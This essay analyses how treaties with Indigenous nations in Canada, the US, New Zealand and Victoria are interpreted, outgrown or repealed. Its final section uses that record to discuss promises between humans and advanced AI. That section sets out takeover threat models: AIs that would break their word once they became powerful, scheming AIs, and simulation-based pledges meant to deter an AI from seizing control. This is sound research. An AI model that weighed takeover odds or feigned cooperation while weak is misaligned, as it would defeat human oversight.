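After so long, it is also not obvious who should be paid. *Robinson Huron Treaty fund set for one percent* (St.Pierre, 2026) describes a fund for living beneficiaries of the Huron treaty who are not on the current membership lists of its 21 First Nations. Robinson promised the money to chiefs and their tribes, but tribal membership no longer matches descent.

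### Cloth and a medicine chest

The Treaty of Canandaigua, under which the Six Nations still receive their yearly cloth, set aside a fixed $4,500 a year for clothing, livestock, tools and craftsmen, with no clause for raising it. Because the treaty promised a sum of money rather than a certain number of yards of cloth for each person, rising prices and population reduce what each person receives instead of increasing what the government spends.

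The cloth may still be worth more as evidence that the treaty is in force than as clothing. Waldron notes that most treaties simply fall into disuse, as the one behind the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization did. It is hard to say that a treaty has fallen into disuse when the government makes a delivery under it every year. The $4 payments probably have a similar value, since each one is an acknowledgment that its treaty is in force.

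Inflation doesn't erode a promise of goods, but the goods can become obsolete. In Treaty 6, which the Crown made with Cree and other nations on the Canadian prairies in 1876, it promised to keep a medicine chest at the house of each Indian agent for the nations' use. The historian Kenneth Coates, whom Waldron cites, asks whether this now means modern health care or only some patent medicine and a nineteenth-century stethoscope. He also asks whether the farming tools promised in other treaties now include a combine harvester. A government that supplied only a box of 1876 remedies today would be following the words of the treaty but doing little for anyone's health.

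### Fixed terms or a continuing purpose

On a fixed-terms reading, the government owes only the chest, because that is what the words meant when the parties signed. On a purposive reading, it owes whatever now does the chest's intended job. In the ferry example, a government held to fixed terms must keep running the boat after the bridge opens. But if the purpose was to let the villagers reach the mainland for free, a free bus across the bridge would do just as well. A purposive reading can therefore preserve a promise despite a change that might otherwise seem to end it.

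A promise's purpose can be described narrowly or broadly. If the medicine chest was meant to keep basic remedies nearby, the promise would now require a stock of medicines. If it was meant to treat the sick, the promise might require doctors and hospitals, and if it was meant to keep the community healthy, it could require clean water and decent housing too. We can't tell from the wording which purpose to choose, and the cost of keeping the promise depends almost entirely on that choice.

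Canadian courts combine the two approaches. Under rules that the Supreme Court repeated in *Restoule*, judges give a treaty's words the meaning they had for both parties at the time and resolve doubts in favour of the Indigenous side, but they must not adopt a meaning the language does not allow. Treaty rights are also not frozen at the date of signing, so judges must allow for modern ways of exercising them. Judges can reject the wooden box fairly easily under these rules, but choosing between a pharmacy and a hospital is harder.

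Waldron worries that flexible readings leave the treaty with no role. A New Zealand judge once said that the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi must be applied "to give fair results in today's world". Waldron replies that anyone who can do this must already know what would be fair without the treaty. The judge then reads the treaty to fit an opinion that the treaty was supposed to guide.

Flexible readings can also weaken Indigenous nations' rights. Some lawyers would interpret old treaties in light of present environmental concerns, which could limit hunting rights that the text leaves unlimited. Waldron thinks this would often be a forced reading, because many nations of the time saw nothing wrong with hunting a scarce animal until none were left. He would prefer a government to admit it is departing from the treaty because circumstances have changed.

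In *Ground-rules*, the legal scholar John Borrows (2006), a member of the Chippewas of Nawash First Nation, argues that treaties are law and that judges should interpret them by contemporary legal principles that respect Indigenous rights, not only by the history behind them. Without treaties, he says, Canada and New Zealand would have to justify their existence by discovery, occupation or conquest, all of which assume that the people already living there counted for less. This is a good reason to want treaties to last, but it is less helpful in interpreting a particular clause, since two judges could both respect Indigenous rights and still disagree about what the medicine chest clause requires.

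*Restoule* avoids much of Waldron's objection because the parties wrote down how the payment should change and what it should depend on. The justices could update the annuity without relying on their own idea of a fair price, and they refused to require a "fair share" because they did not think the treaties promised one. Present opinion had an influence later, when the Crown chose the amount. The court told judges reviewing that amount to consider, among other factors, the needs of both the Superior nations and the wider population, which are largely matters of current policy.

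Other nations have no such clause. Farrell (2026), in *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*, reports that the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation sued the federal government in July over a payment that has stayed at $5 since Treaty 8 was signed in 1899. Chief Allan Adam says his ancestors expected the benefits to last for generations without losing value. That expectation seems natural, but the Supreme Court described the Robinson treaties as a departure from the fixed annuities used elsewhere. A judge who rules for the Athabasca Chipewyan will probably have to base the duty to raise the payment on the promise's purpose, with much less support from its wording.

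## Can a later generation decide that a treaty is out of date? New Zealand and Victoria

In the Canadian annuity cases, both sides accepted that the treaties were still in force and argued about what they required. A government might instead argue that an old treaty no longer suits the country. Waldron tried out this argument on the Treaty of Waitangi as a "thought-experiment" in his 2005 lecture. Politicians in New Zealand and in the Australian state of Victoria have since tried to rewrite or repeal treaty commitments, mostly for other reasons.

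### What the chiefs signed in 1840

The Treaty of Waitangi has three short articles. In Article 1 of the English text, the chiefs cede sovereignty to Queen Victoria. Article 2 guarantees them their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they want to keep them, and gives the Crown the first right to buy any land they wish to sell. Article 3 gives Māori the Queen's protection and the rights of British subjects.

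More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, nearly all of them on copies in Māori. The missionary Henry Williams and his son translated the English draft overnight. In their version the chiefs gave the Queen *kāwanatanga*, a word that missionaries had made from "governor", and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of a chief, over their lands, villages and treasured things. A chief who heard it read aloud could reasonably have thought he was accepting a governor to control the settlers while he went on governing his own people. The Waitangi Tribunal concluded in 2014 that the northern chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. New Zealand governments nevertheless maintain that the Crown has sovereignty.

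The choice of text affects whether the treaty could be out of date. If the chiefs kept only property, the later growth of the state took away little that the Crown had promised them. If they also kept authority over their own people, the promise was partly a limit on the state, and the state's growth may be better evidence that the Crown broke the treaty than that the treaty is out of date.

### What Ngāi Tahu lost and got back

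The Crown bought the Ngāi Tahu tribe's 34 million acres in deeds signed between 1844 and 1864, for about a tenth of a penny an acre. In the largest purchase, Kemp's Deed of 1848, it paid £2,000 for some 13.5 million acres. The sellers were to keep their homes and food-gathering places, and expected more land once surveyors had mapped the area. The Crown's agent then set aside 6,359 acres for 637 people, just under ten acres each. Matiaha Tiramorehu, a Ngāi Tahu leader, wrote to complain in 1849.

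For more than a century, no institution could properly judge the tribe's complaint. Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 but let it consider only new breaches until 1985, when it was allowed to look back to 1840. The tribunal mostly makes recommendations, so after it reports on a claim, the tribe negotiates with the government. It reported on Ngāi Tahu's claim in 1991. In 1998 Parliament enacted a settlement that gave the tribe an apology, NZ$170 million and the right to buy certain Crown properties.

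The settlement came to $5 for each acre the tribe had sold. Estimates of the tribe's loss generally exceed $10 billion, so the money replaced less than 2 per cent of it. In return, Ngāi Tahu gave up the right to bring further claims over events before September 1992. The country's settlements total well over $2 billion, which is less than New Zealand spends on public pensions in two months.

Ngāi Tahu and the Waikato-Tainui tribe, which settled in 1995, did protect themselves against one change of circumstances. They worried that tribes that held out for longer would get better terms, so each obtained a clause promising top-up payments if the total for all tribes passed $1 billion in 1994 money, to keep its share at about 16 or 17 per cent. The total passed that mark, and the Crown has been making the payments since 2012. The parties have disputed the calculation, but the Crown cannot choose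 the figure, whereas it could under the Robinson treaties in Ontario.

### Waldron's case that the guarantee is obsolete

Waldron points out that the treaty changed its own parties. On the conventional reading, the chiefs stopped being sovereigns when they signed, so an agreement between nations became an arrangement within one. He thinks it could still become obsolete. Ordinary contracts can lapse when their purpose fails, and few constitutions have lasted as long as the treaty.

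Waldron's main argument is that many tribes have kept their names but lost their functions, since large numbers of Māori have not looked to them for welfare or protection in two or three generations. He criticises a Court of Appeal decision, made about five years before the lecture, that only tribes could benefit from a settlement of Māori fishing claims because the Crown had made the treaty with tribes. The decision excluded the newer organisations that served Māori in the cities. Waldron sides with the dissenting judge, Ted Thomas, and thinks the majority was too formal.

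He would like New Zealand to ask, as American officials do when a group claims rights under an old treaty, whether the group has kept up an organised tribal structure. He reasons similarly about the foreshore and seabed, which he says tribes held in 1840 as part of their responsibility for governing a region. Since the Crown now has that responsibility, he sees little sense in treating the seabed as tribal property that can be claimed against the Crown.

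Waldron's other argument is that the state has changed. The distinction between the Crown's sovereignty and the chiefs' authority may have made sense in 1840, but the state has since taken on far more tasks, and he thinks these need fairly uniform authority across the country. He compares this change with the one that ended the Ottoman capitulations. He suggests that the guarantee of chiefly authority may now be "fairly meaningless".

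The fishing case supports a narrower conclusion. If many Māori have lost touch with their tribes, that is a good reason to pay some of the redress through urban organisations, but not a reason for the Crown to owe less. The functions of tribes can also change. Ngāi Tahu has used its settlement to build a large business, and in 2006, the year after the lecture, it started a savings scheme that adds to its members' deposits. The political theorist Kenneth Minogue, whom Waldron quotes, feared that treaty settlements would "retribalise" Māori in this way. But if tribes can regain their functions once they have some money, the loss looks more like a result of poverty than a permanent change.

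### Bennett and Roughan's reply

In a 2006 reply to Waldron, Mark Bennett and Nicole Roughan object that he treats *rebus sic stantibus* as a principle in its own right, when it is a narrow exception to the rule that states must keep their treaties. Anyone who relies on the exception has to accept the rule, and therefore that the Treaty of Waitangi binds the Crown. That would be a significant concession because, as Bennett and Roughan explain, New Zealand courts can enforce the treaty only as far as Parliament has written it into statutes.

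They also complain that Waldron never says how large a change must be to count as fundamental. They suggest that a change should count only if nobody could reasonably deny that the old circumstances have gone and that the obligation no longer holds. The treaty easily survives by that standard, because many Māori still belong to tribes and look to them for leadership. The standard may be too strict, though, because a party that benefits from an old treaty can usually find some reasonable ground for denying that it is obsolete. A looser test might be whether the promise could still be of any use to the people it was made to, and the treaty would pass that too.

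The changes have also affected some tribes much more than others. Bennett and Roughan argue that if the treaty is an agreement among many parties, a change in the Crown's relations with some of them can't end it for all. This argument is less convincing, since the Crown might be released from its promise to one tribe and remain bound to another. But officials would then have to judge each tribe separately and decide how much it matters that following *tikanga*, Māori law and custom, has become an individual choice, as the scholar Hirini Moko Mead observes.

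The hardest objection for Waldron is that the Crown produced much of the change. He addresses this in discussing the clean-hands rule. The International Law Commission thought a government could never escape a treaty by citing a change in its own attitude or policy, but Waldron thinks that view is far too strong. East Germany's attitude to the West was part of what changed in 1990, yet it would be absurd to hold East Germany to the Warsaw Pact. Waldron concludes that New Zealanders may take notice of the growth of the state even if the Crown is responsible for it.

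Bennett and Roughan reply that the end of the Cold War was far beyond East Germany's control, whereas in New Zealand the stronger party forced the change on the weaker one. The wording of the rule also supports their reply, because it covers changes that result from a breach. East Germany had not brought about the end of the Cold War by breaking the Warsaw Pact. The Crown did break the Treaty of Waitangi, and people with ten acres each had little reason to stay on that land.

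It is hard to say how much of the change the breaches caused. About a quarter of Māori lived in towns in 1945, and about four-fifths did by the 1980s. City jobs attracted people from tribes that had kept some land as well as from those that had lost it. The welfare state also grew in countries that had no such treaty. So the clean-hands rule weakens Waldron's argument about tribes more than his argument about the state.

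His argument about the state has a different weakness. He accepts that American tribes govern territory inside a modern state, but says New Zealand has nothing equivalent, because its tribes have no comparable land base and Māori and non-Māori live side by side. This is a problem for anyone who wants tribal governments on the American model. But in the South Island, the lack of a land base is what Ngāi Tahu complained about, so the Crown can hardly use it as an independent reason for ignoring the promise of chiefly authority.

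Bennett and Roughan argue that international law on indigenous peoples' self-determination would allow the treaty to be revised as long as Māori groups were behind the revision. That would be closer to a release than to supersession, because the people who received the promise would be changing it.

### A bill to define the treaty

The treaty has reached New Zealand's statutes mostly through references to its "principles". Parliament used the phrase in 1975 without defining it, so judges and the tribunal worked out what it meant, including duties of partnership and good faith. In November 2024 the small ACT party, led by David Seymour, introduced the Treaty Principles Bill, which would have replaced their work with three statements:

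- The government has full power to govern, and Parliament full power to make laws.
- The Crown respects the rights that tribes had when they signed, but where these differ from everyone else's rights, only if a treaty settlement includes them.
- Everyone is equal before the law.

Seymour argued that the treaty promised all New Zealanders the same rights, not that it had lapsed, and he wanted voters to confirm his definition in a referendum. But the second statement in that definition would have had much the same effect as Waldron's suggestion, because any chiefly authority that the Crown had not yet recognised in a settlement would have lost its legal force.

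On 10 April 2025 Parliament voted the bill down by 112 to 11, with only ACT in favour. The governing National Party had promised ACT that it would support the bill only as far as a committee. Police estimated that about 42,000 people marched to Parliament against the bill, and roughly 90 per cent of more than 300,000 submissions opposed it.

A referendum on the meaning of the treaty would mostly record the opinion of the side that made the promise, because non-Māori voters outnumber Māori by more than four to one. Bennett and Roughan cite a 2006 survey in which 82 per cent of Māori agreed that the treaty was the country's founding document and belonged in any future constitution. Among other New Zealanders, 47 per cent agreed and 27 per cent disagreed.

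Smaller changes attracted less opposition. National's 2023 agreement with another partner, New Zealand First, provided for a review of every law that mentions the treaty's principles, except settlement laws, to replace each reference with something more specific or remove it. In October 2025 Parliament made it harder for tribes to prove customary title to the foreshore and seabed, and applied the new test to some cases that courts had already decided. The next month it removed school boards' duty to give effect to the treaty.

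It isn't clear whether this will continue, because the election of November 2026 had no clear winner. National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, and need the seven seats of the centrist Opportunity party (MacManus 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had repeatedly promised not to work with Opportunity, but Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, reports that he dropped the promise once the result was official. Oliver thinks a government is unlikely before the new year. The partners Luxon needs contradict each other on a number of policies (Chapman 2026, *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*). The review began with a coalition agreement, and the next agreement could easily end it.

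### Victoria's treaty and the promise to repeal it

Britain made no treaty with Aboriginal people when it claimed Australia. The Victorian government signed Australia's first treaty with them in November 2025, with an elected body called the First Peoples' Assembly of Victoria. It came into force on 12 December 2025, according to Matters Journal's *Understanding Victoria's Historic First Treaty with First Peoples*. The Australian Human Rights Institute's *The new Victorian government has vowed to repeal the First Nations Treaty*, by the legal scholar Harry Hobbs, describes the three parts of Gellung Warl, the institution that the Statewide Treaty Act created. The Assembly speaks for Aboriginal Victorians in government decisions, a second body monitors how well the government serves them, and a third continues an official inquiry into the state's past.

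The negotiators knew that the treaty might not last. The legal scholars Hamilton and Hobbs write that, after nearly a decade of preparation, the talks took less than a year, partly because the negotiators wanted an agreement before the election of November 2026. They had seen voters across Australia reject a national Indigenous advisory body, the Voice, in a referendum in October 2023, and new governments in Queensland and the Northern Territory then abandon their treaty processes (Hobbs and Neudorf 2025, *Lawmaking by a First Peoples' Representative Body*). Queensland's government introduced a bill to repeal its Path to Treaty Act within weeks of taking office in 2024, which went against the wishes of many Indigenous people, according to Brennan (2024) in *Queensland government shuts down truth-telling Inquiry*. The governing party had voted for the act the year before, when it was in opposition.

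Victoria's opposition, a coalition of the Liberal and National parties, had also once backed the treaty process but withdrew its support in early 2024. While Parliament was debating the treaty bill, the coalition pledged to repeal the law within 100 days of winning office, according to SBS's *Victorian Coalition pledges to tear up Treaty laws if elected in 2026*. It won the election of 28 November 2026, ending 12 years of Labor government. Xinhua's *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria* (2026) lists debt, public safety and alleged corruption in building projects among the criticisms of Labor. Many coalition voters were therefore probably not voting mainly about the treaty, though the coalition had made its plan public.

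The new premier, Jess Wilson, confirmed the repeal the day after being sworn in. She says it will save A$1 billion over ten years, roughly a tenth of one per cent of the state's budget each year. That figure leaves out the cost of the department for Traditional Owners that she plans to create instead (Brennan, 2026, *New Vic Premier removes Indigenous flags from briefing room*). Wilson says she wants to focus on results in health, education and justice. Meriki Onus, a co-chair of Gellung Warl, replied that they agree on the aims and that the treaty is the way to achieve them. Onus's argument has some force, because one of the bodies Wilson would abolish exists to check whether government services are achieving those results.

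None of this is an argument from changed circumstances. The treaty is a year old, and Victoria's population, its economy and the situation of Aboriginal Victorians are much as they were when the state signed it. The main thing that has changed is the government. This seems a good reason to keep the International Law Commission's rule, which Waldron wanted to relax, that a change in a government's own policy cannot release it from a treaty. He was thinking of slow changes in how a whole society understands the state. But a new government could easily describe its election victory as such a change, and anyone applying a relaxed rule would have to tell the two apart.

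Repealing the Statewide Treaty Act would abolish Gellung Warl, but some of the other institutions have a different legal basis. An earlier law set up the Treaty Authority, an independent umpire for negotiations. The Self-Determination Fund, which supports Aboriginal groups in those negotiations, is a charitable trust meant to be permanent. The government can easily stop paying into the trust, but money already in it is much harder to recover. Repeal also would not mean that the Assembly had released the government from its treaty obligations. The Assembly has asked the government to talk and has not agreed to end anything.

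*Victoria's apology to First Peoples vanishes from Premier's website* (Brennan, 2026) reports that the state's formal apology to Aboriginal people, which Jacinta Allan delivered in Parliament as premier, has also disappeared from the premier's website. This may mean little, because a new premier's staff often clear out the old one's pages. The apology is still on the parliamentary record, and a repeal can't remove it.

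### Why an ordinary statute is a weak place to keep a promise

A parliament can generally repeal whatever an earlier parliament enacted. If a treaty has legal force only through an ordinary statute, every new majority can therefore decide again whether to keep it. The four places whose treaties have come up so far differ a great deal in this respect:

| Place | What gives the treaty legal force | What the state needs in order to override it |
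|---|---|---|
| United States | The constitution ranks treaties with federal statutes | A clear act of Congress, and payment if it takes treaty land |
| Canada | The constitution, since 1982 | A justification that satisfies a court |
| New Zealand | Whichever statutes refer to the treaty | A majority in a single-chamber parliament |
| Victoria | The Statewide Treaty Act 2025 | A majority in both houses, within the limits of federal law |

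A small risk of repeal at each election adds up. Victoria votes every four years, so it will hold about 15 elections in the next 60 years. If each had an independent one in ten chance of producing a majority that wanted to repeal a particular law, the law would have about a 21 per cent chance of surviving all of them. At one in fifty, it would have about a 74 per cent chance. Repeal is also quicker than enactment. Victoria took nearly ten years to prepare its treaty, and the new government plans to repeal the law in about three months.

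New Zealand's settlement laws are also ordinary statutes, yet they have survived several changes of government since 1995. Ceremony may have helped a little. *The Role of Parliament in Indigenous–State Agreement-Making* (2026) mentions that Queen Elizabeth II personally signed the Waikato-Tainui settlement act, but a later parliament could repeal it by the usual procedure. The terms of the bargain probably matter more. Ngāi Tahu gave up its historical claims in exchange for its settlement, so a parliament that cancelled it would have to face those claims again. The Crown had also handed over most of the money at the start. Victoria's government would face no revived claims if it repealed the treaty, and most of what it promised lies in the future.

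Population size also matters. Māori are almost a fifth of New Zealand's population and have reserved seats in Parliament, while Aboriginal people are about 1 per cent of Victoria's population. A New Zealand party that attacks the treaty risks losing votes it may need, although this risk did not prevent the removal of the school boards' duty.

Federal law might give Victoria's treaty some protection. The lawyer Jabri Markwell (2026), in *Jess Wilson plans to repeal the Treaty*, argues that repealing it without First Nations' support or a replacement could breach laws against racial discrimination. Such a claim is possible because federal law prevails over state law in Australia. In 1988 the High Court used the Racial Discrimination Act to strike down a Queensland law that would have wiped out Torres Strait Islanders' land claims. But the Queensland law would have taken away old property rights,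 and it will be harder to persuade a court that a state discriminates by abolishing an institution it created a year earlier.

The previous government could have tried to put the treaty in the state constitution, which already contains Victoria's ban on fracking, so that repeal would need more than an ordinary majority. Lawyers doubt how far a state parliament can bind later parliaments this way, and a landslide might give a later government the larger majority anyway. The opposition could also have complained, with some justification, that Labor was using a temporary majority to bind voters who might disagree. New Zealand's settlement laws have avoided most of that complaint because both of its main parties have negotiated settlements when in office. The Victorian Assembly had lost the support of one of the state's main parties nearly two years before it signed the treaty.

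## What does the treaty record suggest about promises between humans and advanced AI?

Several treaties with indigenous nations protected the weaker side less as the gap in power grew. People who worry about advanced AI cite this history because the gap between humans and AI systems could become much larger than the gap between the United States and the Sioux ever was. Either side could end up the stronger one. An AI might promise something to humans while they can still switch it off, and then become more powerful than they are. Or humans might promise something to an AI and still be in charge, with other AIs working for them, when the time comes to keep the promise.

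### When the AI is the stronger party

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use the treaty record in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a young AI that doesn't care what humans want but that humans could still shut down. It promises that if humans let it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, it will spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans should refuse, because the AI wouldn't keep its word.

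One reason is that a superintelligence probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. They think humans evolved a distaste for cheating because a good reputation helps people who deal with each other repeatedly, and because natural selection could produce a simple instinct more easily than the ability to calculate when cheating would help. They doubt that AI training would produce the same instinct. The other reason is that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

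In game theory, players who meet repeatedly can keep each other honest because each can punish the other's cheating in the next round. If both know which round is the last, neither can be punished for cheating in it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the European powers that drove Native Americans off treaty land were, from their own point of view, in the last round. Their other example is the East India Company, which offered in the eighteenth century to help Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's army, become the region's ruler. Soon afterwards the Company itself effectively ruled Bengal.

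Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the strong don't always cheat. In some cases a European power mostly kept its deal with a tribe, and some of those tribes still exist. Many rulers have also rewarded foreign supporters generously. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to human feelings about honour, which vary widely and which they don't expect an AI to share.

When the United States removed the Cherokee in 1838, it still had a reputation to lose, because it would go on ratifying treaties with other tribes for another thirty years. But the tribes could not legally sell their land to anyone else, even if they didn't trust the United States. This seems to strengthen Yudkowsky and Soares's case, though they don't make the point. A superintelligence might deal with humans for centuries and still have little reason to be honest if humans had nobody else to deal with.

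Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle is that humans couldn't tell a real commitment from a false one. They compare humans to someone considering an $8,000 used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The salesman knows whether it works, but the buyer doesn't. The buyer should pay only if at least four in five such cars work, and a salesman who notices the buyer's ignorance will bring out a broken one. Superintelligences might solve this problem among themselves by reading each other's minds. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute has designed simple programs that do something similar, cooperating only after proving that the other program will cooperate too. Humans can't inspect an AI this way, let alone the superintelligence it would become.

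Indian nations couldn't see the government's intentions, but they could watch what it did. Red Cloud, who had led the war over the forts, did not sign the Fort Laramie treaty until the Army had left them. This was a sensible test, and the government passed it, but it couldn't show what the government would do once it wanted the Black Hills and had the power to take them. Good behaviour from a young AI would likewise be weak evidence of what it would do once its aims and power had changed, even if the AI was sincere.

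Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest thinking of the mature AI as a different person from the young one. Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. A state remains the same party to its treaties after everyone who signed them has died, but other states help enforce that rule, and nobody could enforce it on a superintelligence. Even when the same people remain in charge, they may not keep the promise. Generals William Sherman and Alfred Terry were among the commissioners who made the Fort Laramie treaty. In 1876 Sherman commanded the Army, and Terry led one of the columns it sent against the Sioux.

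*Honorable AI*, a note on the online forum LessWrong, is more hopeful. Its author believes that some humans would keep a promise even to very strange aliens, so it should be possible to find or build an AI that would do the same for us. Such an AI would never lie and could bind itself to future actions. Humans could offer it half the universe in exchange for stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI for a thousand years, and it could truthfully agree only if it had already made itself into something that would follow through. But the author admits that most people probably aren't this reliable, that dishonest AIs would also say yes, and that nobody yet knows how to make or recognise an honest one.

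### Would AIs respect human property for their own sake?

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, gives a reason for AIs not to rob humans that doesn't depend on honour. His *The case for AI property rights* (2026) proposes letting AIs earn wages, own property and make contracts under the same rules as everyone else. The other 49 US states could amend the constitution and take Alaska's total wealth, which is about $1 trillion. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because people everywhere would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to rob humans. Even a very capable AI might expect newer models to make it obsolete one day, so it shouldn't want a rule that lets the productive rob the unproductive.

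The treatment of the Cherokee is an obvious objection. Assadi replies that President Thomas Jefferson had a better policy than Andrew Jackson. Jefferson wanted the tribes to take up modern farming so that they would need much less land and could give up the rest without harm. Assadi says this was working with the Cherokee until settlers invaded their land and Jackson, partly out of racism, broke the government's word. Assadi thinks breaking it was a mistake even by the standards of American self-interest, because it made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened the Indian Wars, and that an AI that calculated its interests properly would do better.

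The two presidents' policies were not so separate, since the government promised in 1802, under Jefferson, to obtain Indian land for Georgia. Assadi is probably right that removal made later negotiations harder, but the United States still got the land it wanted, so the penalty was too small to deter it. If breaking the treaties was irrational, that is also a reason to worry about AIs that miscalculate or hold a grudge.

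The Cherokee had also done much of what Assadi hopes will protect humans. They had taken up modern farming and set up a government resembling the American one, but their property still wasn't safe. The Georgians who won Cherokee land in the lottery don't seem to have concluded that their own farms might be next. Racial categories made it clear whose property counted, so American property law worked well enough for those it protected. This is an inference from the treaty history, but Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about AIs in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* They argue that AIs could steal from humans without making each other nervous, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief.

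Assadi's best answer is that the future may not contain such a clear line. If there are many kinds of AI with different abilities, some of them working alongside humans in the same organisations, an attack on the weakest group might alarm the next weakest. This depends on AI developing gradually. Assadi grants that humans would be in more danger if a separate, very powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly, as British settlers did in Tasmania. But Assadi puts the chance that software improvements alone will cause an explosion in AI abilities at only 5 to 10 per cent.

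On an episode of the podcast AXRP (2026), Assadi adds that conquerors usually leave the conquered some of their property. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols reportedly planned to turn northern China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. But these people were useful to their conquerors as taxpayers or local rulers. Assadi's proposal is meant to protect humans even after their labour is worth nothing, and none of these cases involved people in that position.

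The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, worried about a chain reaction in which the first AI to rob humans leaves the others with less reason to hold back. If each AI independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of robbing humans, the probability that at least one does so is about 39 per cent for 100 AIs and 92 per cent for 500. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police each other, as the United States should have policed settlers on Cherokee land. The Army did police the Black Hills for a while, but stopped once the president decided that he also wanted the land.

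### Pledges to reward an AI that spares humanity

In the opposite case, humans make the promise and later have the power to break it. A deterrence pledge is a promise that a future civilisation will reward AIs that spared humanity, or withhold the reward from those that did not. David Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson on a message board called SL4. Matolcsi's own version, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), also appeared on LessWrong. It goes like this:

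1. Suppose that humanity eventually builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, and comes to control a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a little of its wealth on simulating societies that are about to build their first powerful AI. The simulations are so detailed that a young AI inside one can't tell that it isn't in the real world.
3. Some of these AIs take over their simulated worlds. If one leaves the people alive and free, and modifies itself so that it can never harm them, it gets ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, the most it can expect is a computer to run on.
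4. An AI that takes over the real Earth doesn't know whether it is in a simulation, so it may spare the humans in case it is.

Matolcsi assumes that sparing Earth costs the AI one planet if its world is real and earns it ten if its world is a simulation. But the AI may also doubt that the simulators would pay. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that it is in a simulation of this kind. By sparing the humans it loses half a planet on average, and it gains five planets multiplied by the chance it gives to being paid. It breaks even if that chance is 10 per cent. The same calculation for other cases, assuming the AI cares only about how many real planets it gets, gives:

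| Chance the AI gives to being in such a simulation | Trust in payment at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 9 per cent | even complete trust is not enough |

An AI that left humans alone might give up more than one planet, because it might also take longer to start expanding into space. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce the resources it could reach by at most a hundred-millionth. Matolcsi would offer the AI more than that as compensation.

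The scheme avoids one of the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares raise, because the simulators, rather than present-day humans, would work out whether an AI meant to keep its word. They would do this with the help of their own superintelligence.

Matolcsi quotes Soares's other objections to such schemes. One is that humanity's chance of success might be tiny. If success depended on 75 lucky coin flips, the odds against it would be about 4 × 10²² to one, and the few successful civilisations could barely secure a single star on behalf of all the others. Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that, and that running more simulations can make up for lower odds. Soares also suspects that a successful civilisation would rather spend its resources on itself. Matolcsi replies that many people alive now, himself included, would give up a few planets to save Earth elsewhere.

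Whether the heirs would pay is much like whether governments kept their treaties. Matolcsi and Soares don't discuss treaties, but the treaty record is more direct evidence about the heirs than about a superintelligence, because human states made those promises too. The AI would also have done its part first, like a nation that ceded its land in return for future payments. By the time payment fell due, it would be a program running on its debtor's computers, more completely in its debtor's power than the Sioux ever were in the power of the United States.

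Governments have kept some treaty promises, though. The United States still sends cloth to the Six Nations, and Canada still pays the $4 annuities. Both promises cost almost nothing and were clear about what was owed. The Crown did much worse at keeping its promise to consider raising the annuities as the land produced more. If this pattern holds for AIs, an offer of ten planets out of billions of galaxies would be more believable than an offer of a percentage of everything, because the heirs would barely notice the loss and couldn't easily dispute the amount.

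The heirs also wouldn't all have to agree for a promise to be kept. When the Senate approved the Treaty of New Echota, the 15 senators who voted against it had no way to let the Cherokee stay. But a small group of heirs with a few planets of its own could pay an AI without the majority's help, as long as the majority didn't forbid it.

### What a doubtful promise is worth

Suppose humans promise an AI 1 per cent of all future resources, and it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance they will keep the promise. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the promise is worth 0.1 per cent of the total. That can still sway an AI that gives up less by cooperating. An AI with a one in 2,000 chance of seizing everything gives up only 0.05 per cent, so it should accept, while one with a one in 100 chance gives up 1 per cent and should refuse.

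In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who has written several pieces on bargaining with AIs, considers a more generous offer, in which humans sincerely offer half of all future resources. He supposes there might be a 50 per cent chance that they follow through, and that the AI might halve the value again because it can't fully trust the evidence it sees. The offer is then worth 12.5 per cent of future resources to the AI, which Finnveden thinks might deter a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success. He is hesitant about giving up so much to deter such an attempt.

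Smaller deals may work with AIs that want less, and some might be mostly satisfied with a millionth of the universe. Finnveden thinks they would probably get that much even without a promise, because at least one person in a thousand would be sympathetic enough to give a thousandth of what they own to these AIs. This would require someone to have kept the information needed to compensate the AIs, including their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

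Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to have much chance of taking over. It applies Fearon's commitment problem to them and concludes that the main obstacle to deals is making human promises believable. It counts humanity's record of sometimes keeping promises as a reason for an AI to trust them, and its record of breaking them as a reason for doubt. An AI trained on historical texts would probably know about both.

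Nobody can turn the treaty record into a single probability that humans will keep a promise to an AI, and the alliance figures don't apply to that case either. But if the history lowered the AI's estimate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the promise of 1 per cent of resources would have an expected value of only 0.01 per cent of resources. Humans could offset that by offering ten times as much, but Redwood's paper warns that an implausibly large offer may be less credible.

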